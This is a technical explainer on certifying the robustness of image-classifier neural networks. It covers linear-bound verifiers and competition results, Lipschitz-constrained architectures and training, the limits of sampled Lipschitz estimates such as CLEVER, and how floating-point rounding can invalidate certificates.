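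Each split adds a condition, for example that the unit's input z is at least 0. β-CROWN includes this condition by subtracting β·z from the margin, where β is a non-negative number. When z is at least 0, the subtraction never raises the margin, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. A good choice of β makes the bound higher, because the subtraction raises the result for inputs that violate the condition.

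### Where verifiers stand in 2026

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers presented the results in July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as robustness in a given region, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of problems can total at most six hours, or about 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems.

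Eleven teams took part in the 2026 competition, and the organisers ranked 13 tools. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of unit states. For smaller networks, it can also call a mixed-integer solver. α,β-CROWN accepts networks with convolutions, residual connections and transformers, and was entered for every set of problems.

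The ranking scores tools relative to each other, so the best tool on each set of problems receives 100 points however many problems it solved. A high total therefore does not mean that most image networks can now be verified.

These verifiers have a weakness in L2, where a Lipschitz constant can do better. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, tested a CIFAR network with nine layers, 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters. Verified accuracy here is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies:

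| Method | Verified accuracy in L2 |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (cutting planes) | 6.0% |
| product of layer norms | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The linear methods took up to 289 seconds per image, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds, and the product of layer norms took almost no time. This product, the simplest Lipschitz bound, certified about eight times as many images as the best of the three established verifiers, though it would probably do much worse on a network with large layer norms.

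The linear methods do badly because they enclose the L2 ball in a box before they choose their lines. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball. Suppose a function sums 100 ReLUs, each with its own input, and the inputs vary within an L2 ball of radius 0.1 around zero. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when every input is 0.01. The box lets each input range from −0.1 to 0.1, so the upper line for each ReLU is half its input plus 0.05. The 100 lines add up to half the sum of the inputs plus 5, which can reach 5.5 over the ball. The L2 Lipschitz constant of the sum is 10, which gives a bound of 10 × 0.1 = 1, equal to the true maximum.

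SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of such lines but recalculates the constant term for the ball. In the example, it lowers the constant from 5 to 0.5, so the bound becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is also exact. The formula comes from a semidefinite program that the verifier does not have to solve. The verifier tunes only one extra number per layer, whereas a full semidefinite method needs n² numbers for a layer of n units and cannot handle a network of this size. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new bound can be up to √n times tighter than the usual one.

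### When function values are enough

The covering proof needs only a valid K and the test results, so a grid check is still useful when a verifier cannot read the network, for example if a company keeps its weights secret but provides a guaranteed K. The tester does not need software that supports the network's layers. The system can also include steps that are not neural networks, such as resizing an image, if their Lipschitz constants are known and included in K.

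The check is practical when the perturbation has few parameters, even if the image has many pixels. For example, a tester might add the same amount b, between −0.2 and 0.2, to every pixel of an image and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance between two such images is at most the difference between their values of b. With K = 40 and a margin of at least 0.5 at every test point, testing 17 evenly spaced values of b is enough to prove that no brightness change in this range alters the network's answer.

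Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle. The tester needs a limit M on how far the image moves in L∞ per degree, and uses K·M as the constant. The tester can then use DeepGO's one-dimensional search to choose which angles to test, keeping K·M fixed so that the result remains a proof.

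## Training networks so that one test point is enough

For an image network, a grid check is feasible only if a single test settles it, which requires the margin m to exceed K·d. Networks trained in the usual way tend to fall far short of this. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image network, around one small photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, so K must be at least roughly 150. The tester can ask for a different network whose constant is small and known from the start, instead of refining the grid.

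For this to work, the known bound has to be close to the true constant, and training has to reward large margins.

### Where √2 comes from

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the list of scores changes by at most the distance the input moves, with both measured in L2. The test follows in three steps:

1. Move the input from x to x′, and let s be the list of changes in the scores. Its length is at most ‖x′ − x‖.
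2. The lead of class c over class j changes by s_c − s_j. For a given length of s, the worst case puts everything into these two scores, so that c falls by ‖s‖/√2 and j rises by ‖s‖/√2. The lead then shrinks by √2·‖s‖.
3. Within distance ε, the margin therefore falls by at most √2·ε. If the margin at x is greater than √2·ε, the answer cannot change.

Adding the separate constants of the two scores would give 2 instead of √2 and make every certified radius 29% smaller.

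Most papers report results for a small perturbation, ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.2. An image from CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, consists of 3,072 numbers. An L2 perturbation of 36/255 can change one of them by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by 0.65 of a level each.

### Layers that never stretch a change

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to ensure this is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, usually estimated with power iteration. The smaller singular values, the stretching factors in other directions, can still be far below 1. If ten layers in a row halve a change in the input, the change shrinks by a factor of about 1,000. The network is then much flatter in that direction than its bound of 1 allows, and its margins are smaller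 than they could be. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a 1-Lipschitz object detector, avoids spectral normalisation because the small singular values also weaken the gradients.

An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every change. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, which makes the product of layer norms exact for a stack of such linear layers. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must erase some directions, but it can preserve the rest.)

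An ordinary training step would destroy the orthogonality. Many methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix V and compute W from it. The Cayley transform first forms A = V − Vᵀ and then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

With two inputs, A has the rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), where a is a number. For a = 0.5, W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. Every value of a gives a rotation, so training can change a without restriction. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn.

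Björck iteration instead repeats the step

W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. *LipSSD* first rescales the matrix with power iteration, which can underestimate the norm and leave a singular value slightly above 1. One exact Björck step repairs this. For example, it takes 1.1 to 0.985, and no starting value up to 2 ends above 1.

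Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the Fourier transform to turn a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. They make each matrix orthogonal with the formula I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses vectors in the span of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged. The formula gives an exactly orthogonal matrix in real arithmetic, whereas an iterative method that stops early may leave the Lipschitz constant above 1.

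Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do without V. Each training step multiplies W by a small rotation, computed from the first few terms of a series. After each pass through the training data, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error. They also do without convolutions. They prove that a convolution on one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

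### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope is zero for negative inputs. If half the units in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over them all, each layer shrinks the gradient by a factor of √2, so ten layers shrink it by a factor of 32.

MaxMin avoids this loss. It takes the units in pairs and outputs the larger value first and the smaller one second. Since it only reorders numbers, the gradient keeps its length. (GroupSort does the same with larger groups.)

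For the function |x|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1, the product bound is exact with MaxMin but too large with ReLU. With ReLU, |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs a first layer with the column (1, −1) and a second with the row (1, 1). Each has L2 norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With MaxMin, the first layer can be the column (1, −1)/√2. Sorting its outputs gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with the row (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1.

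### Layers built from the LipSDP condition

ReLU can also work if the layer includes a shortcut from input to output. LipSDP starts with a finished network and looks for a bound. Several groups have reversed this and found formulas that satisfy its condition for any choice of weights. The convex potential layer, or CPL, computes

h − (2/‖W‖²)·W·ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

To see why its constant is at most 1, let h change by δ. The inputs of the ReLUs change by a = Wᵀδ, and their outputs change by some e. The squared length of the change in the layer's output is

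‖δ‖² − (4/‖W‖²)·aᵀe + (4/‖W‖⁴)·‖We‖².

The third term is at most (4/‖W‖²)·‖e‖². The inequality that LipSDP uses for ReLU gives aᵀe ≥ ‖e‖², so the second term cancels or outweighs the third, and the output changes by no more than δ. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, so a ReLU layer can represent this function with an exact bound after all.

Kuang and colleagues list two layers related to this one. SLL replaces ‖W‖² with a diagonal matrix computed from sums of the entries of WᵀW, so it does not need power iteration. The Sandwich layer uses a Cayley transform to directly parameterise the weights that satisfy LipSDP's condition.

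### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certificates valid but useless. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) addressed this with Lipschitz-margin training. As Brau and colleagues present it, training subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. To count as correct, the network must then score the correct class above every other class by more than this amount.

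For example, a network with Lipschitz bound L = 1 might give three classes scores of 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3, where the first class is correct. For ε = 36/255, training subtracts 0.2 from the correct class's score, leaving 1.9, which is still the highest. For ε = 108/255, it subtracts 0.6, leaving 1.5, which is below the second class's 1.6, so the loss pushes the network to widen the gap between the two scores.

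GloRo networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, build the test into the classifier. They add an extra class, whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·L·ε. If the predicted class beats the extra class, the input has a certificate at radius ε. Otherwise the network abstains. In the example, the extra class scores 1.8 at the smaller radius, so the input has a certificate, and 2.2 at the larger radius, so the network abstains. Training uses the ordinary loss with one more class. GloRo estimates the layers' norms during training rather than forcing the layers to be orthogonal, and the loss favours weights with a small L. The final certificate still needs a guaranteed bound on L, computed without harmful rounding errors.

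Lai and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can fit large margins on all images, so increasing the margin on an easy image leaves less capacity for the others. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with the ordinary loss, 0.275 with a loss that rewards all margins equally, and 0.284 with theirs.

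### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, appears to have the highest certified accuracies at a radius of 36/255. The table compares it with BRONet, by Lai and colleagues. The ImageNet photographs fall into 1,000 classes. All figures are percentages reported by the networks' own developers, and the radii are in L2.

| Data | Network | Generated images added | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
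|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
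| ImageNet | BRONet | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

Diffusion models generate the extra training images. For BRONet, Lai and colleagues added 4 million to CIFAR-10, 1 million to CIFAR-100 and 2 million to ImageNet.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images, although it has 2 billion parameters and BRONet has 86 million. However, LipNeXt was trained without extra data. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of LipNeXt for the much larger radius of 1. That version certified 22.4% of the ImageNet test images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet, but its ordinary accuracy dropped to 41.0%.

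The ranking depends on the radius. An older network built from almost-orthogonal layers has a certified accuracy of 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 without extra data. This is higher than either newer network, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%. Transformers are not in the table because, according to Brau and colleagues, none has yet been certified at comparable radii.

### What Huster and colleagues proved

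Some researchers have attributed the low certified accuracies to the method itself. They usually cite *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018), but its results are narrower than the title suggests.

They first prove that strong Lipschitz certificates exist. If examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and certifies each one at radius c/2. The function equals 1 or −1 at each example and moves towards zero at rate 2/c around it. They report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in L2 distance, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about 16 times 36/255. They concede that this function would probably do poorly on new images.

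Their negative result concerns ReLU networks whose Lipschitz bound is the product of layer norms in L∞. They prove that if this bound is k, then along any straight line, the absolute changes in the output's slope and the absolute slopes at the two far ends add up to at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes add another 2, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n turns has a total of 2n + 2, so k must be at least n + 1. With nine turns, the certified radius is therefore at most a tenth of what the true Lipschitz constant of 1 would give.

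Huster and colleagues extend this limit to L2 by arguing that a matrix's L2 norm is never greater than its L∞ norm. This is false, because the column (1, 1) has L2 norm 1.41 and L∞ norm 1. Even if it were true, the L2 bound would then admit more networks, so the limit would not follow for L2. The problem with |x| still exists in L2, though. Brau and colleagues cite a separate result by Anil and colleagues that ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot represent |x| while preserving the size of the gradient.

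The theorem does not cover MaxMin networks or layers with a shortcut, and the exact bounds given above for |x| show that both can avoid the problem. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function in the L∞ setting. Murari and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with shortcuts. Both results are for functions with a single output.

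### Leino's reply and its limit

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that for any decision boundary of a Lipschitz function, there is a Lipschitz function with the same boundary whose one-point certificates identify exactly the inputs that are robust at radius ε. With two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is such a function. It is positive on one side and negative on the other, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value at x is the maximum safe radius.

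He also proves that this fails if the function has to be piecewise linear, as networks built only from linear layers and ReLU or MaxMin are. Suppose the network answers B where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and A elsewhere. The function max(−x₁, −x₂) is zero on this boundary and has Lipschitz constant 1. At (−0.1, −0.1) it equals 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1, but the nearest boundary point, the corner at (0, 0), is 0.141 away. The radius and the distance differ because the inputs at distance 0.1 from the corner form an arc, while the function equals 0.1 along two straight lines.

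The share of points near a corner that are robust but get no certificate grows with dimension. Leino considers the cube of side ε opposite a corner where d perpendicular faces meet. If the function's level sets run parallel to the faces, no point in the cube gets a certificate at radius ε. With d = 2, 79% of the cube lies within ε of the corner, so the other 21% is robust but uncertified. With d = 10, that share is 99.75%.

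A piecewise linear network can approximate the arc with many short pieces, but it needs extra capacity to do so. Leino suggests using activations that allow curved functions. LipNeXt and the ImageNet version of BRONet already have one curved step, because they pool each channel by taking the L2 norm over all pixels. When Lai and colleagues introduced this pooling, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 36.6% to 37.1%, although they chose it because it preserves norms.

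### What remains of the gap

Out of every 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the best LipNeXt classifies about 93 correctly and certifies 82. On ImageNet the figures are 57 and 41. The images it classifies correctly but doesn't certify may still be robust, since certified accuracy is only a lower bound on the share that is robust. A local Lipschitz constant or a verifier might certify some of them.

The existence proofs by Huster and colleagues and by Leino don't show that training can find the function in question. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. They prove that for any number of training examples there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

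In this construction, each input has one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label, and many large coordinates that determine the same label through an arbitrary rule. An attacker can erase the tiny coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, each 1 or −1. These values have 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them.

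Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images robustly and then do much worse on new ones. This suggests that too little data, rather than limited expressiveness, holds the networks back. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt model on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding generated images to its training data.

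However, generated images seem to improve certified accuracy less than real ones do. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, but BRONet gained only 7.7 points.

Increasing a network's capacity can also raise certified accuracy, at least on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0% with the same training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger of two LipNeXt models had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (43.3% against 45.9%).

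## Sampled constants and rounding errors

Even with the correct formula, a certified radius m/K can be false if K comes from samples instead of a proof, or if the computer rounded m up or K down. The software prints a radius either way, so the fault is easy to miss.

### A spike that every test misses

The largest gradient found at a set of sampled points is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. To see what can go wrong, let the input be a single number z between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

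g(z) = 1 − 0.5z − s(z).

Here s(z) is a spike that three ReLUs can compute. It is zero up to z = 0.332, rises with slope 1,000 to a height of 1 at z = 0.333, then returns to zero at z = 0.334 and stays there. At the top of the spike the margin is −0.167, so the network gives a different answer there. The true Lipschitz constant is 1,000.5.

A tester samples the gradient at 100 random points. There is an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that they all miss the spike, in which case every sampled gradient has size 0.5. The tester then takes K = 0.5 and tests the centres of 100 equal intervals. The spike lies between two of these centres, 0.325 and 0.335, so these tests miss it too. The smallest tested margin is 0.5025, which exceeds the threshold K·r = 0.0025, so the check passes. It would pass even if the tester multiplied K by 200 to be safe, because the threshold would then be 0.5. With the true constant,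 the threshold is 5 and the check correctly fails.

With one input, 10,000 samples would almost certainly find the spike, but with 784 inputs, more samples don't help. The dangerous part also need not be steep. The earlier counterexample to any small set of tests is a margin that is constant except in one box, where it falls to zero or below. With two boxes per axis, random samples have practically no chance of landing in that box, so every sampled gradient is zero and a single test appears to be enough.

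### How CLEVER estimates the constant

Weng and colleagues tried to do better than the sampled maximum by extrapolating beyond it. Their score is called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For an input x of class c and a rival class j, it works as follows:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of x. At each one, compute the gradient of f_c − f_j and its dual norm. Keep the largest.
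2. Repeat this until there are 500 such batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Under this distribution, a maximum falls below y with probability exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y less than a, and never exceeds a. The fit chooses a, b and k to make the observed maxima as likely as possible.
4. Use the endpoint a as the Lipschitz constant. The score for class j is the lead of c over j at x, divided by a, or R if that is smaller.
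5. Do the same for every rival class and keep the lowest score.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, and the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function are bounded. For nearly all their images, a standard statistical test did not reject the fit to the batch maxima.

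That test can only compare the curve with gradients that were sampled. In the 784-input example, all 500 maxima would be zero. The theorem's condition also fails for ReLU networks, strictly speaking. Their gradient takes only finitely many values, so the maximum of a large enough batch almost always equals the highest one, and there is no spread-out limit to fit. (A large network has so many linear pieces that the sampled values may still look continuous.)

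The published results already show that the score is not a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. An adversarial example closer to x than the score disproves it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack found many:

| Network | Rival class | Average L2 distance found by the attack | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | second-highest score | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | second-highest score | 1.128 | 1.383 |
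| MNIST, convolutional with capped ReLUs | lowest score | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, convolutional | second-highest score | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | second-highest score | 0.212 | 0.134 |

Even the average score is too high in the first three rows. On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the score exceeded the attack's L2 distance for 25% of the images when the target was the least likely class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues present CLEVER as an estimate and regard it as accurate for most images, which is reasonable for comparing networks, but it cannot serve as the K in a certificate.

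An older method, tested for comparison, uses slopes between pairs of sampled points. It did much worse. For the convolutional MNIST network, it gave a robustness radius of 9.9, but the attack succeeded at a distance of 2.4. With 784 inputs, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length.

CLEVER can also overestimate the constant. Zhou and colleagues compared it with exact constants for networks with a single input, and its estimates were about 1% too low on average. But for one network with 3,000 hidden units, it returned about 127 at one stage of training, when the true constant was 2.45. No gradient in the region was near 127, so the error probably came from the fit. An overestimate is on the safe side, but this one shows how unstable the fitted endpoint can be.

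### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER overestimates the safe distance when a network has masked gradients, which are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. Gradient masking was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences accepted at one machine-learning conference that year relied on it.

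A network can mask its gradients by first rounding every pixel, for example to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Its scores are then constant almost everywhere, with jumps where a pixel rounds to a different value. CLEVER samples only zero gradients, so it reports R, the highest score it can give, even if the class changes at the next jump. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not apply, but the software cannot detect this. Replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp would give the function a huge Lipschitz constant, but the samples would still miss the ramps.

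Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *On Extensions of CLEVER* to handle masking by combining CLEVER with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. This technique runs the network unchanged but substitutes a smooth function for the non-differentiable step when it computes gradients. In the staircase example, the evaluator could compute gradients as if rounding left each pixel as it was, and CLEVER would then measure the gradients of the network that follows the rounding step. Weng and colleagues demonstrated this on a 121-layer ImageNet network.

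This helps if the evaluator knows which step causes the masking and has a good substitute for it. But the gradients then come from a different function than the one in use. The same paper also proves a new guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers, but estimates the quantity that guarantee requires with extreme value theory. Goodfellow's main objection therefore still stands.

### What samples can guarantee

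More recent methods choose their samples more carefully. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the region into parts and keeps sampling the highest-ranked one, occasionally splitting it in two. A part ranks highly if it has produced a large gradient, or if its gradients vary a lot and it has had few samples. Within 60 seconds, the method handled networks with 11 hidden layers of 64 units, while LipSDP handled nine layers and LipMIP three.

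Nazarov and colleagues show that their sampled estimate of the Lipschitz constant converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but they don't bound the error for a given number of samples. They state that the estimate is always a lower bound, though this requires the software to return a valid gradient at points where the network isn't differentiable. On one large network, LipSDP's upper bound was at least 356% above their estimate. They take this as a sign that LipSDP is loose, and it probably is, but nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to sampling without knowing the exact constant.

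Uniform random samples support the same kind of statistical claim as random perturbations. If none of the 512,000 gradients that CLEVER samples per rival class exceeds L, then with 95% confidence less than about 0.0006% of the region's volume has a gradient above L. But when there are many inputs, a part of the region with a tiny share of the volume can still be nearly as wide as the whole region. With 784 inputs, a box whose sides are 98% as long as the region's contains only about 0.00001% of its volume.

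It is much easier to refute a claimed Lipschitz constant K by sampling than to establish one. A single gradient with a dual norm above K is enough to reject it, as is a slope above K between two test points.

### How rounding breaks a valid proof

All the proofs so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. Actual networks typically use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.0000001 apart near 1 and farther apart at larger values. The computer rounds the result of every operation to one of these numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the same network can therefore produce different outputs on different software or hardware.

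Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. LipSDP's proof requires activations that never decrease, so it does not strictly apply to SoftSign as computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

Such errors are usually tiny, but a network's weights can make them large. Consider the margin

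0.1 − (ReLU(z + 1,048,576) − 1,048,576)

for z between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic this is 0.1 − z, with Lipschitz constant 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1,048,576 are 0.125 apart, so the computer effectively rounds z to a multiple of 0.125. At z = 0.06 the computed margin is 0.1, and the formula m/K certifies a radius of 0.1. But at z = 0.07 the computed margin is −0.025, and the answer has changed after a move of 0.01. The product of layer norms gives no warning, because it ignores biases.

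Two groups have used rounding errors to attack robustness guarantees. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradict an exact verifier's claim that a trained network is robust. They also showed how to design a network that makes a verifier based on looser bounds return wrong results. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found inputs inside the certified radius where rounding changes the answer, for both linear classifiers and neural networks. Linear classifiers are an obvious target because their certified radius equals the maximum safe radius, which leaves no margin for error.

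Programs that compute Lipschitz constants make rounding errors too. Zhou and colleagues built a network with two inputs and two hidden units, and chose a region of radius 10⁻⁷ around a point where two creases cross. The true constant is 0.323. CLEVER returned 0.282, which is 13% too low. LipMIP and Fast-Lip, whose methods are sound in theory, both returned 0.041, which is 87% too low. The likely reason is that 32-bit numbers near this point are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the whole region fits between two neighbouring numbers and the software treats it as a single point. On a small MNIST network with radius 0.001, the same tools' results were less than 0.00001% too low.

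### A norm estimate that settles too low

Power iteration understates a layer's norm if it stops early, and the errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is 1% too low for each of ten layers, the product is 9.6% too low and every certified radius is 10.6% too large.

Power iteration's estimate can still be too low after it stops changing. The first layer of the two-input example has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and its L2 norm is 1.414. Starting from a = (0, 0, 1), power iteration computes Wᵀa = (0, 1) and then returns to (0, 0, 1), so the estimate is exactly 1 in every round. A random start almost never hits this case exactly, but it can come close enough to keep the estimate near 1 for many rounds.

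The remedy is to use a proven upper bound on the norm, such as the one Gram iteration gives. A simpler bound is the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights. For this layer the bound equals the norm, √(1 × 2) ≈ 1.414, but for most matrices it is larger. Computing it takes only additions, one multiplication and a square root, and the program can round each result up.

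### Outward rounding and error allowances

Interval arithmetic applies the same idea to the whole calculation. The program stores each number as a lower and an upper limit, and after every operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. A tester can run the network this way at each test point and use the lower limit of the margin. Because each run starts from a single point, the intervals contain little more than rounding error and usually stay narrow.

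The intervals become wider if the input is a whole box, because the arithmetic does not track which quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x gives the interval from −1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues reduce this effect by splitting the region. For their tiny network, the first interval for the constant ran from 0 to 0.323. The upper limit was already right, and five rounds of splitting raised the lower limit to match. With n inputs, each round cuts a box into 2ⁿ parts, which limits the splitting to about ten inputs.

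Alternatively, the tester can keep ordinary arithmetic and add an allowance to the threshold. Suppose the computed margin never differs from the exact margin by more than E, at any input in the region or at any test point. For an input x′ within r of a test point t:

1. The exact margin at t is at least the computed margin there minus E.
2. The exact margin at x′ is lower than that by at most K·r.
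3. The computed margin at x′ is lower still by at most E.

The computed margin at every test point must therefore exceed K·r + 2E. In the example with the large bias, E is at least 0.0625, so 2E is at least 0.125. The computed margin is only 0.1, so the test no longer gives a false certificate.

A guaranteed bound E on the rounding error can be calculated from the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 weights of size 0.05 and pixels of at most 1, that is 0.0018. The next layer can multiply this error by its own norm and adds new rounding errors, so E grows with depth. E also depends on the number format. In BFloat16, a 16-bit format that some hardware uses for speed, numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart. Rounding two scores of that size can change their difference by up to 0.0625, almost a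 third of the 0.2 margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs at radius 36/255.

### Verifying the certifier and the program

Code for a sound method can still have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier for GloRo networks in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs, and proved that the certifier meets its specification. They also showed that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because they relied on power iteration. A proof about a certifier covers only what its specification includes, so if the specification takes the network's scores as given, the rounding errors in those scores still need an allowance.

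The most complete remedy is to verify the floating-point program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems, written in C. Of these, 108 concern networks whose architecture guarantees an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1. These networks are very small, with two to four inputs and two residual layers of 4 to 24 units. For each one, the verifier must determine whether the output can exceed a stated limit when every input lies between −1.6 and −1.4. In half the problems the limit follows from the Lipschitz constant, so the output should stay within it, while in the other half random testing had already found an output above the limit.

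The verifiers had 15 minutes per problem. CBMC solved 55 of the 108 problems, ESBMC 16 and Pinaka 14. The other five solved none, so the average success rate across all eight was 9.8%. Most of ESBMC's successes were on networks with four-unit layers, and on wider networks it succeeded only when there was a violation to find. None of the tools gave a wrong answer on these 108 problems, but over the whole benchmark about a quarter of CBMC's definite answers were false alarms.

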